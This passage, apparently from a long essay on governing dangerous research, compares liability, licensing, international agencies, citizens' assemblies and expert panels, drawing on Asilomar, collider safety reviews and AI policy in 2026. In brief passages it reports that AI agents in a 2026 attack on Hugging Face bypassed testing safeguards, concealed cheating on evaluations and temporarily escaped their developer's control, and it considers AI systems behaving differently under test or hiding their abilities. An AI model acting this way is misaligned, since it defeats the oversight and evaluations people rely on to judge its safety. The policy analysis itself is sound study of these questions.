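Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, which gives a developer a reason to be careful even when no regulator knows which precautions would work best. It works less well when the damage could exceed everything the developer owns. Suppose a precaution costs $2 billion and removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would do $100 trillion of damage. On average it saves society $100 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot lose more than that, so the precaution saves the company only $1 billion on average, and it has no financial reason to pay for it. Compulsory insurance would help with accidents that insurers could afford to cover, but after an extinction there would be nobody to sue or compensate. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Reuters, 2026) reports that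 senators have discussed a compromise in which developers would owe the public a duty of care and the commerce secretary could ask for proof of reasonable precautions before any accident. It was unclear what would count as "reasonable".

National laws leave gaps that an international agency might fill. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission issued a declaration on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), though other outlets attribute it to 22 countries. They called for mandatory testing before release and asked members of the United Nations to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems crossed certain thresholds. The declaration is not binding and does not define the thresholds, and neither the United States nor China signed it, as Hindustan Times' *World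 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who helped organise it, told Politico he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) points to the IAEA's shared vocabulary for classifying accidents, a modest but useful service, and to the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report certain outbreaks by a deadline. An AI agency could probably start with services like these. OpenAI has called for a much stronger organisation, through which countries could slow frontier development when necessary, as Gizmodo reported. No agency could do that without the consent of the countries where the developers work.

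Differential technology development means speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. Bostrom recommended it in *Existential Risks*, partly because he doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial potential. Funders can begin it without a ban or a treaty. In October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell proposed public-private partnerships to build AI tools that detect attacks, repair vulnerabilities and protect critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. But many protective tools are also dangerous. A program that finds flaws in software helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, so someone has to predict which side will benefit more. A protective technology may also arrive too late if nobody slows the dangerous one.

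### Capture, ageing thresholds and slow agencies

Critics of licensing fear that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Regulators need these companies' expertise, and a big company can afford paperwork that would ruin a small one. The 2023 proposal is open to this suspicion because employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write it. Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, an Iranian report relaying Reuters and Politico, describes a US bill that Anthropic said reflected its earlier proposals. Under that bill, only a judge could halt a model, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. Companies could also pay their own assessors if the payment did not depend on the result.

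A careful developer also benefits when its careless rivals have to comply with a rule, so a company's support does not make the rule bad. But the bill's terms would leave the burden of proof on the government, and an assessor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee is fixed. Anderljung and colleagues suggest subsidies to help small developers comply. Mengesha's related proposal for a public registry of companies' crisis plans would have an independent panel with rotating members set the scenarios and auditing rules. These measures would reduce capture, though regulators would still depend on people with close ties to the industry.

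Fixed thresholds also go out of date. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If training became twice as efficient every year, then after three years developers could build an equally capable model with one-eighth of the computing, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the law would not cover them. A threshold can also become too strict if it still covers models that people have used safely for years. CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* recommends raising the limit once models above it prove safe, but a higher limit would also exempt more of the capable models that developers learn to train with less computing. An authority therefore needs the power to raise or lower the threshold,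 and to cover models based on their capabilities as well as the computing used to train them. Broader powers make it harder for developers to know in advance what the law requires.

Agencies are often slow and short of staff. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when its new powers began. Even Bores and colleagues, who wrote state AI laws, expect the technology to advance faster than governments can act. In September 2026 they asked AI companies to supplement government action by immediately agreeing on a pace of development that third parties could verify.

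Slowness is a weaker objection to licensing than to ordinary supervision, because applicants have to wait for a slow licensing authority, whereas companies under a slow supervisor carry on with work that nobody has checked. Kelsey's delays kept thalidomide off the American market. But delays also give applicants and politicians a reason to press for quick approval. A licensing authority therefore needs enough staff to refuse bad applications and to approve good ones without long delays.

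Differences between jurisdictions add another burden. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of American state laws would be expensive and self-defeating, and calls for a single federal law to override them. A weak federal law could then prevent states from passing better ones. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, opposed a proposal to override state laws for three years because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Trahan's revised bill would set a minimum standard and leave stricter state laws in force.

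### Where a licensing authority still needs expert foresight

A licence changes what happens while experts are uncertain, but licensing still depends on their advice. Legislators need it to decide which activities to cover, and the licensing authority needs it to choose tests and set an acceptable level of risk. Lorica, who is sceptical of new rules, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026) who would set the criteria for judging whether a model is safe enough to help develop its successor. The European Commission already relies on a panel of scientific experts, including Yoshua Bengio. The Commission's AI Office followed the panel's advice when it asked OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

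Authorities can miss hazards for the same reasons as anyone else. If Berg had needed a licence for his tumour-virus experiment in 1971, officials would have had to consult biologists like Pollack to learn why it might be dangerous. Without a warning from them, officials might have approved it.

Evidence of safety is especially hard to judge for AI. A UN scientific panel found that the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack had bypassed testing safeguards and concealed attempts to cheat on evaluations, dpa-AFX reported. Unlike a drug, an AI system might behave differently because it is being tested, so a good result may show only that the system can recognise a test. Specialists have to judge how far to trust such results. An authority could at least collect their judgements through a structured method such as IDEA, using specialists the applicant does not pay.

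The table below compares the main approaches in their usual forms. The public assemblies in the last row are panels of citizens, usually chosen by lot.

| Approach | Who decides | What triggers action | Who bears the burden of proof | What enforces it | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert deliberation | Researchers in the field | A colleague's warning | At first, whoever raises the alarm | Reputation and funders' conditions | Researchers underrate the risks of their own work, or outsiders ignore the agreement |
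| Structured foresight | Officials or funders, on a panel's advice | A high ranking or estimated probability | Nobody formally | Nothing, unless an authority adopts the advice | The panel misses the hazard, or nobody acts on its warning |
| Moratorium | Researchers, funders, legislators or governments | A plausible and grave hazard | Those who want to proceed, until any end date | Peer pressure, loss of funding, or law | Some people continue, or nobody uses the time to learn |
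| Licensing | An authority with legal powers | An application to do the work | The applicant | Inspection, revocation, fines and prison | The threshold misses dangerous work, or industry captures the authority |
| Liability | Courts | Actual harm and a claim | Usually the person harmed | Damages | The damage exceeds what the defendant can pay, or leaves no one to claim |
| International body | Member governments | A reported incident or a crossed threshold | Depends on the treaty | Inspection and pressure from other states | The leading powers stay out or block action |
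| Public assembly | Citizens, usually as advisers | A question from a government or other sponsor | Depends on the question | Political pressure, unless the law makes the result binding | The sponsor frames the question narrowly or ignores the answer |

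## The case for public deliberation and the case for waiting for evidence

A licensing authority, a horizon scan and a conference like Asilomar all rely on specialists to say which dangers deserve attention. Democratic critics object that this gives specialists a decision that belongs to everyone. Advocates of waiting for evidence object that until a hazard has appeared, nobody, specialist or citizen, knows enough about it to justify restricting research.

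### How Asilomar set the terms of debate

In March 2015 a group of biologists including Paul Berg and David Baltimore proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes to the human genome. CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise technique for editing DNA, had made such changes look feasible. The US National Academies announced an international summit and cited Asilomar as a precedent. Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut (2015) replied in *CRISPR Democracy* that Asilomar was a poor model.

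Jasanoff and colleagues object that the organisers of the 1975 conference decided beforehand what would count as a danger, not that the biologists overlooked one in the laboratory. The organisers asked how to keep harmful organisms contained, a technical question on which biologists are the authorities. Everyone else could then join the debate only by accepting the scientists' account of what was at stake. Someone who asked who would own the new organisms, or whether anybody should alter human heredity, seemed to have missed the point or misunderstood the science. Yet according to Jasanoff and colleagues, studies of technical controversies have repeatedly found that public opposition comes from different ideas about how to live well with a technology, not from ignorance.

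Jasanoff and colleagues' main evidence is the long dispute over genetically modified crops. The scientists at the Asilomar conference in California did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess its risks reliably, and nobody from the developing world attended. When American regulators later approved such releases with little public notice, activists had to sue to obtain the environmental reviews that the law already required. Boycotts, import restrictions and the destruction of research plots followed around the world. Jasanoff and colleagues interpret this as citizens reopening the questions that Asilomar had excluded. That is plausible, but they do not show that a broader conference would have prevented the dispute, and farmers and shoppers might have rejected the crops anyway.

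The evidence that the debate narrowed is firmer. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, a history of the debates in Germany and the United States, finds that at the start of the 1970s the central question was how far people should go in altering human nature. From about 1975 to 1977, American media coverage turned to regulation, escaped microbes and the autonomy of science. Shortly before the conference, Kenneth Quade, a citizen of Pembine, Wisconsin, wrote to Berg asking about the moral and political questions. The later debate did add one subject, the public's part in such decisions. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

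Berg thought that the scientists' openness had earned them public trust. Hurlbut disagreed in *Science* in January 2025. He accepts that self-regulation may win the public's acquiescence and protect scientists' autonomy for a time, but argues that it has ultimately produced "reactive distrust". It is hard to say who is right, because nobody knows how much people would have trusted biologists if Congress had written the rules. *A Reset for Bioethics*, a 2025 statement by the organisers of an international summit on genome editing, calls for ending the "science-and-technology first approach" and considering a wider range of questions.

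The democratic critics also want the public to be able to refuse a technology outright. Jasanoff and colleagues note that when Germany's national Ethics Council considered the genetic testing of embryos before implantation in 2011, 11 members opposed it under any circumstances, and a majority of 13 would allow it only under strict conditions. Supporters of a moratorium want a right to refuse too, but they usually appeal to danger. The German minority thought a society could reasonably reject even a safe technique if it violated the society's fundamental norms.

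### Who attended in 2025

The organisers of the anniversary summit tried to answer criticism of the 1975 meeting by inviting a wider range of people. Abugu (2025), who attended the summit as a young crop scientist, recalls this with approval. Some researchers had also changed their minds. The American scientist Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that researchers should not be the only people with a say in how science moves forward.

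Other observers thought the summit had changed little. Kosmehl (2025), in *The new "Spirit of Asilomar"*, writes that most participants worked in biotechnology and had trained in the United States, and that those from poorer countries did not help organise the working groups. By her account, people worried less about safety than about public distrust of biotechnology, and nobody asked how the field had lost the public's trust. Stevens and Newman (2025), in *Asilomar déjà vu?*, reported before the meeting that the organisers had refused entry to at least one scientist who criticised such technologies. They also objected that participants could declare any working discussion off the record, and that human genetic engineering was again missing from the programme. Bossu (2025), in *The Asilomar 2025 conference, a pipe dream*, found that the one entreaty on human genetic modification only called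 for an international debate. In a joint statement reported by CSNN, several groups rejected the summit altogether as a closed-door event for screened participants.

Kosmehl, Stevens, Newman and Bossu all write as critics of biotechnology, and none counts the participants by occupation. Kosmehl attended on a grant, so the organisers did not exclude every opponent. But a more varied guest list would not fully answer the democratic critics, because guests do not choose the agenda. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) concludes that at both meetings the public was mainly an audience and rarely helped to decide what responsible science should mean. It also finds that the 2025 meeting had wider participation but produced weaker commitments. The scientists of 1975 promised to restrain themselves, which the NIH could turn into rules, whereas the signatories of 2025 asked other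 people to act.

### How a deliberative poll works

If the public is to decide, somebody has to find out what it thinks. Ordinary polls record opinions on subjects that most people have barely considered, while open consultations attract those who already feel strongly. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* presents the deliberative poll as a way to avoid both problems and learn what the whole public would think under good conditions. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes its steps:

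1. Researchers poll a random, representative sample of citizens on a set of policies.
2. The participants receive balanced briefing materials.
3. They discuss the policies in small groups.
4. They question experts who disagree with one another.
5. The researchers poll them again.

Researchers can also poll a control group that does not deliberate, to estimate how far opinion would have moved anyway. If support for a law rises from 50 to 62 per cent among participants and from 50 to 54 per cent in the control group, deliberation accounts for about 8 points of the change. In past polls, participants have often changed their views substantially and learned a lot. They have also become less polarised on complex policies, though *DeliberationBench* does not extend this finding to issues that are mainly symbols of identity.

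A citizens' assembly also selects its members at random, but they usually meet for longer and write joint recommendations. Dryzek, Nicol and colleagues (2020) proposed a global assembly on genome editing. Its members would meet for a week or more, hear experts and advocates, talk in small groups with a facilitator, and agree on a report in full session. A committee drawn from the relevant interests and fields of expertise would make sure they received balanced information.

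One of the larger recent exercises was an online deliberative poll on AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, 503 people from the United States and India took part in November 2025. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing materials, and some of them answered participants' questions. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of them in medicine and finance, but were open to these riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action. They also wanted agents to ask people about their cultural norms instead of assuming them. The Lab's announcement does not include how many people held each view before and after the discussion, so readers cannot tell from it how much deliberation changed participants' views.

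A month earlier the Lab had run a poll on Colorado's law on automated decisions, with 202 participants nationwide and 52 from Colorado. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports control groups of 273 nationwide and 67 in Colorado. Even with perfect random selection, a result near 50 per cent among participants would have a margin of error of about 7 points either way nationally and about 14 in Colorado.

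Selection is never perfectly random, because people can decline. For a 2026 assembly in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, organisers invited 5,000 residents and 376 applied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' assembly recommends care chatbot*. The organisers chose 78 people who matched the population in age, gender, origin, education and size of community. Matching on these traits cannot correct for any difference in outlook between the 7.5 per cent who applied and everyone else.

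Small assemblies can also miss unusual opinions. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes a Swiss panel of 40 people that made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control. If one person in twenty holds a certain view, a random group of 40 has a 13 per cent chance (0.95⁴⁰) of including nobody who holds it. This matters especially when the unusual view is a warning. Dryzek (2025), in *Toward a Global Deliberative System for Genome Editing*, therefore recommends over-sampling marginal views and recruiting people with a personal stake. The Innovative Genomics Institute explains that all 22 members of a British citizens' jury on editing embryos had first-hand experience of genetic conditions. They understood what was at stake for patients but were not a sample of the public.

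### What lay panels can judge

One objection to public deliberation is that a panel of citizens cannot discover a technical hazard. Five hundred randomly chosen people could have discussed refrigerators for a month without working out that CFCs destroy ozone. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, supports assemblies but would not ask them to diagnose a technical failure. Assemblies work too slowly, usually lack the specialised knowledge, and might need information that is dangerous to share. For example, an assembly on virus research could not safely be given full instructions for making a deadlier virus.

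Democratic critics can accept all of this. Even if only experts can find a hazard, deciding which questions to ask and how much risk to bear is not a technical matter. Xiyue suggests that assemblies should settle values and acceptable risk beforehand, limit what officials may do in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether they kept to those limits. Lay people may also be able to assess safeguards that experts propose. A panel of residents did so during the dispute over recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *A Controversy On Tape* quotes Rae Goodell, who wrote that people largely considered the process democratic and the outcome reasonable.

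The choice of questions can affect which hazards anyone finds. The Asilomar organizers left biological weapons off the agenda, for example, and a wider group might have challenged that choice. But the people who objected in 1975 were scientists in one of the working groups, so the example also supports giving dissenting experts more influence.

Assemblies are still subject to framing, because somebody has to write the question. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that participants in deliberative polls choose from a restricted list of options written by others. In the poll on AI agents, which involved Meta, Microsoft and four other companies, people considered how developers should build and deploy agents, but the published results do not cover whether developers should do so at all. Jasanoff and colleagues had already criticised most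 public engagement as one-off consultation on narrow terms. They prefer a process that returns to its original questions as experience accumulates. A report described in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends a standing citizens' assembly on AI for Britain. Such an assembly could work this way if its members had some control over the agenda.

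Consent is harder to obtain for an existential risk than for a local one. The residents of Cambridge could reasonably decide what happened in their own city, but no national assembly can accept a risk of extinction on behalf of the rest of the world. A global assembly would come closer to obtaining consent, though governments would not have to follow its advice and future generations could not take part.

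### Wildavsky on trial, error and resilience

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, gave the classic argument for waiting in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation, predicting and preventing dangers before they do harm, from resilience, the capacity to cope with dangers once they appear and learn from them. He thought governments relied far too much on anticipation.

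Wildavsky's argument starts from the fact that the same thing often both causes and prevents harm. A vaccine, for example, protects many people and injures a few. A government that forbids every trial until it is proven safe therefore loses the safety improvements that some of those trials would have produced, and hardly anyone notices the loss. Precautions also cost money, and Wildavsky held that richer societies are generally safer because they can afford better food, housing and medicine. An expensive precaution against a doubtful hazard may therefore lead to more deaths than it prevents.

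Trial and error lets many people try different things on a small scale, so most mistakes are small and other people can learn from them. Knowledge, wealth and good communications help against almost any danger, including those nobody predicted, whereas a specific precaution is wasted if experts chose the wrong hazard.

Suppose that experts list 100 possible hazards, only one of which is real, and that a government can afford to prevent ten. If the experts cannot tell which hazards are more likely, the government has a 10 per cent chance of preventing the real one. Suppose also that the same money could improve emergency services enough to halve the damage from any of the hazards. Improving emergency services is then the better choice unless the experts can put the real hazard among their top ten more than half the time. Wildavsky himself accepted anticipation where people could predict a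 danger well and knew what to do about it.

### Permissionless innovation

In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the American policy analyst Adam Thierer used a similar argument to propose a legal default. He argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models without asking permission, unless those who want to stop them can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He thinks society can deal with most problems as they arise, through lawsuits, insurance, changing habits and, if necessary, narrow laws. His favourite example is the internet. American companies in the 1990s could start an online service without a licence, and he credits this freedom for much of what they achieved.

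He objects most to basing policy on worst-case scenarios, because preventing every imaginable disaster also prevents the best outcomes, which are hard to imagine in advance. An official in 1995 could have listed many ways to misuse the internet but would probably have missed most of its benefits.

Thierer makes an exception to the rule, allowing some precaution when a threat is tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. An existential hazard would be irreversible and catastrophic, but it might not be tangible or immediate until the technology existed. By then, if Collingridge was right, the technology would be much harder to control. The exception could therefore cover a finished doomsday weapon but not the research that led to it.

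### Probabilities that nobody can verify

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor direct their objection at the numbers. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider three ways to estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction:

- Induction uses the frequency of similar events in the past, as an insurer does with car accidents. No past event is similar enough to extinction by AI.
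- Deduction derives the probability from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can partly do for asteroids. There is no such theory of how AI would develop and cause extinction.
- Subjective estimation relies on a person's judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the results as guesses that look more rigorous than they are, since nobody can check whether a forecaster is any good at predicting events of this kind.

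They add a political argument that resembles the democratic critics' case. In a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. A government that halts AI research owes the public an explanation, and somebody's intuitive estimate of the risk is not enough. Lower standards would also make it easier for people with worse ideas to impose them. If one government can ban a type of AI system because of an unverifiable probability, another could ban a vaccine on the same grounds.

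Narayanan and Kapoor favour government policies that would be useful across a wide range of risk estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. In later work they also make resilience their main approach to catastrophic risk, as Wildavsky did.

Their argument is strongest against expensive restrictions. Suppose expert estimates of the risk run from 0.01 to 10 per cent. A precaution that costs one-hundredth of the loss it would prevent is worth taking only if the risk is above 1 per cent, and the experts disagree about whether it is. If the precaution costs only one part in 100,000 of that loss, the threshold is 0.001 per cent. Every expert's estimate is above that, so their disagreement does not affect the decision. A long halt to AI development would be costly, and its advocates can make the cost look small only by assigning an enormous value to the future. The decision then depends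 on that value, which nobody can verify either.

Narayanan and Kapoor face a further difficulty. If nobody can show that the probability is high, nobody can show that it is low either, so a government that permits the research is also acting under uncertainty. They would answer that the state needs a reason to restrict people, but people don't need a reason to act. This is again a dispute about the burden of proof, which the unreliability of the estimates cannot settle.

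Their standard would still admit some unprecedented hazards. Molina and Rowland had no earlier cases of ozone depletion to draw on, but they could reason from known chemistry. Experts who can describe a mechanism in similar detail deserve much more attention than those who can only estimate a probability.

### Errors that people can survive

Critics of Wildavsky and Thierer usually reply that trial and error works only if people survive the errors. In the example of the 100 hazards, emergency services were worth the money because they halved the damage, but they would be useless against a hazard that killed everyone. Someone who believes an experiment could cause extinction therefore cannot consistently agree to run it to find out whether it does.

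The reply does not apply to most technologies. An accident with a delivery drone or a driverless car can kill people, but others can investigate it and change the design. Editing an embryo's genes may harm the child and that child's descendants, which is a strong reason for caution, but it does not threaten civilisation. The reply also does not show that a feared hazard is real. The hazards feared at Asilomar turned out to be almost non-existent.

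The case against waiting for evidence is also weaker where serious failures are likely to follow milder ones. Investigators could learn from the attack on Hugging Face, for example, because the damage was limited. If AI systems become dangerous gradually, developers will learn what to correct from more incidents of this kind. If a system could hide its abilities until it was beyond anyone's control, earlier incidents might not give adequate warning. Much of the disagreement about whether to wait for evidence on AI is about which of these is more likely.

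Finally, the reply can count against caution when stopping research is also dangerous. Halting virus research, for example, might delay a vaccine. The case against waiting is therefore clearest for research that could cause a catastrophe in a single step, would give no milder warning first, and is not needed to prevent some other disaster. To decide whether a particular experiment fits this description, officials or citizens would still have to ask specialists what it could do.

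## How well expert panels have judged hazards in advance

Specialists' advice about a dangerous experiment is useful only if they can judge the danger in advance. The biologists at Asilomar overestimated it. A panel of computer scientists who met at the same place in 2009 may have underestimated the danger of AI. Physicists who reviewed the safety of particle colliders reached a conclusion that still stands, although some of their arguments for it were flawed. All of these groups wrote down their judgements, so later readers can check them against events.

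### Computer scientists at Asilomar in 2009

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), commissioned a study of AI's long-term effects on society, which he chaired with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI asked the panel's 25 members, all prominent researchers, to consider whether machines might one day match or surpass human intelligence and whether people might lose control of them.

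The AAAI panel's members divided into three subgroups, which examined the pace of progress and popular fears about control, nearer-term problems, and ethics and law. After several months of discussion by email and telephone, 19 of them met at Asilomar on 21 and 22 February 2009. Horvitz and Selman (2009) admit in their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that they chose the site mainly because it was a lovely place to think. They also wanted to echo the social responsibility of the biologists' 1975 meeting there, but saw little other resemblance. The biologists had faced a sudden advance and a moratorium, whereas AI had progressed so gradually that its own researchers found the pace somewhat disappointing.

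The first subgroup discussed the "intelligence explosion", an idea that the statistician I. J. Good published in the 1960s. Good reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The panel was sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The subgroup suggested that scientists tell the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were, explain why experts felt comfortable, and redirect attention to shorter-term problems. This message did not come across well in the press. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists a New York Times article from that July headlined "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

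Horvitz and Selman recommended sharing the reasons for the experts' comfort, but their report does not give them. It also gives no probability or date for anything the panel thought unlikely, so its central judgement is very hard to score.

### What the panel anticipated

The panel did better on the nearer-term problems. Its members warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn and reason, gather information about people from many sources, and act against them in secret. They knew of no such attack but recommended starting defensive research without waiting for evidence of one. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports the technical part of the warning, although it came from an OpenAI test rather than from criminals.

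They also called for research on verifying the range of behaviour of complex computer systems, to reduce unexpected outcomes. Even members who doubted that people would lose control of AI could support this. The panel also wanted systems that could explain their reasoning and uncertainty, and smoother ways for people to take control back from a machine. The ethics subgroup asked who would be liable when an autonomous system did something costly and unforeseen, and how people would respond to machines that seemed to care about them.

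The panel therefore identified many of the right hazards, including the one it dismissed. It was worse at judging how soon the more extreme hazards might matter and what to tell the public.

### How opinion changed

According to Selman's later slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, the panel generally felt in 2009 that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. Warnings came mostly from outside the field, and the panel found them alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

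Selman gave machine perception as the main reason. For fifty years, researchers had written planning and reasoning programs that assumed somebody else would supply the visual and audio input. Once computers began to see and hear, this earlier work became more useful. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains networks of simple artificial neurons on large amounts of data. The core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Researchers had known about the technique for over twenty years, but Selman noted that nobody had predicted this advance and that many had abandoned neural networks.

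Selman found no consensus on what to do. He thought AI would be harder to restrict than recombinant DNA, because the same methods are used in both harmful and harmless products. Horvitz set up a programme at Stanford University to produce an assessment every five years. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asked how well researchers had predicted past advances, and listed loss of control among the questions to study. But he expected the harm from delays in using AI to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. Regular reassessment is a sensible remedy for a panel that may be wrong about timing, provided the technology does not change too much between reports.

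### The September 2026 paper

Twenty-two researchers published a very different judgement on 28 September 2026, in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and two members of the 2009 panel, Horvitz and Sheila McIlraith. The paper argues that governments should urgently prepare for an intelligence explosion, which it defines as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Some members of the 2009 panel had asked for more precise definitions of this kind. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) also works on such definitions, and warns that AI could speed up faster than safety research or a company's own deliberations.

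The main evidence is that AI systems already do much of the work of building AI. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August 2026. If AI could do all of it, a company could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands it employs today.

Adding researchers might not keep progress accelerating, because discoveries become harder once the easy ones have been made. Chan and colleagues describe this balance with a number, *r*, the returns to research effort. If *r* is below 1 after full automation, the growing difficulty outweighs improvements in the AI workforce and progress fades. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate. If *r* is above 1, the improvements more than offset the growing difficulty and progress accelerates.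 Estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. At those values, and with no other obstacle, progress would become ten times faster than today's within about a year and a half.

Software improvements alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest models grow. Chan and colleagues say there is too little evidence to know whether they do. Some tasks may also resist automation, and training a model can take three months however clever the researchers are. According to the paper, productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed to start an explosion. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports that outside observers interpret the same facts differently. Some see the beginning of Good's feedback loop, while others compare AI tools to earlier conveniences such as modern programming languages.

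Several contributors to the 2026 paper work for companies that benefit when people believe AI is powerful, but they recommend outside auditors and possible limits on those companies. They also chose to write the paper together, so we can't tell from their agreement what most AI researchers think.

### Whether the panel of 2009 was wrong

The incidents of 2026 do not refute the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control. Neither has happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their developer's control only temporarily and within limits.

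But the incidents are evidence on the other side. If someone in 2009 put the chance of an eventual large-scale loss of control at 5 per cent, and believes an incident of this kind is twice as likely if such a loss is coming as if it is not, she should now put the chance at about 9.5 per cent. How far she should move depends on that ratio, and experts disagree about what it is.

The panel's advice has held up less well than its scepticism. It wanted scientists to reassure the public about a danger whose probability it had not estimated, and within about five years many researchers no longer shared its confidence. It would have been safer to say what kind of progress should change people's minds. Computers that could see and hear would have been a good example, since they eventually changed many researchers' minds.

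### Physicists on the safety of colliders

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. Some people feared that it might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed this in a published letter, but mentioned another speculative danger, the strangelet. This is a hypothetical lump of matter containing "strange" quarks, which are absent from ordinary atoms. If strangelets were stable and had the right properties, one might convert every nucleus it touched into strange matter until it had converted the whole Earth.

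Wilczek called such a disaster "not plausible", but *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes a surge of media inquiries. The laboratory's director then asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the danger. They finished by the end of September 1999 and concluded that there was no reason to delay. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, consider three possibilities:

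- **A black hole.** They calculated that gravity in the collisions would be far too weak, at about 10⁻²² of the strength of the nuclear force.
- **A change in the vacuum.** Empty space might have a more stable state, and a violent enough collision might start a transition that would spread at the speed of light. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have already caused about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹, so they put the probability below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.
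- **A strangelet.** Four unlikely conditions would all have to hold. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would need a negative charge, since positive ones are harmless.

The panel added that cosmic rays have struck the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter. But strangelets made on the Moon might move too fast to survive, while a collider could produce slow ones, so the comparison required further assumptions. The panel relied mainly on theoretical arguments.

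### Adrian Kent's critique

The Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent accepted that the theoretical arguments were generally convincing, but he objected to how physicists had described the risk. In the first version of its review, the panel derived several upper limits from the survival of the Moon. One of these limits allowed a chance of about 1 in 10,000 that RHIC would destroy the Earth, and the panel said this limit still left "a comfortable margin of error".

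In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003) took the upper limits that physicists had offered as reassurance about the chance of an experiment killing everyone, and multiplied them by the number of people alive. With 6 billion people, a 1-in-10,000 chance means an average of 600,000 deaths. The panel's revised calculations lowered the limit to 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 deaths. Another team's limit of 2 in 100 million still allowed 120 deaths, and Kent observed that nobody would approve a physics experiment certain to kill 120 members of the public. These are the highest figures consistent with the evidence from the Moon and stars, not estimates of what would happen.

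Kent later guessed that the panel had taken strong evidence against a near-certain catastrophe at RHIC as strong evidence against even a small risk of one. If a catastrophe had been nearly certain, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would have been about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, effectively zero. But at a risk of 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have made only one such strangelet on average, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent chance (e⁻¹) of surviving, so its existence does not rule out a risk of that size.

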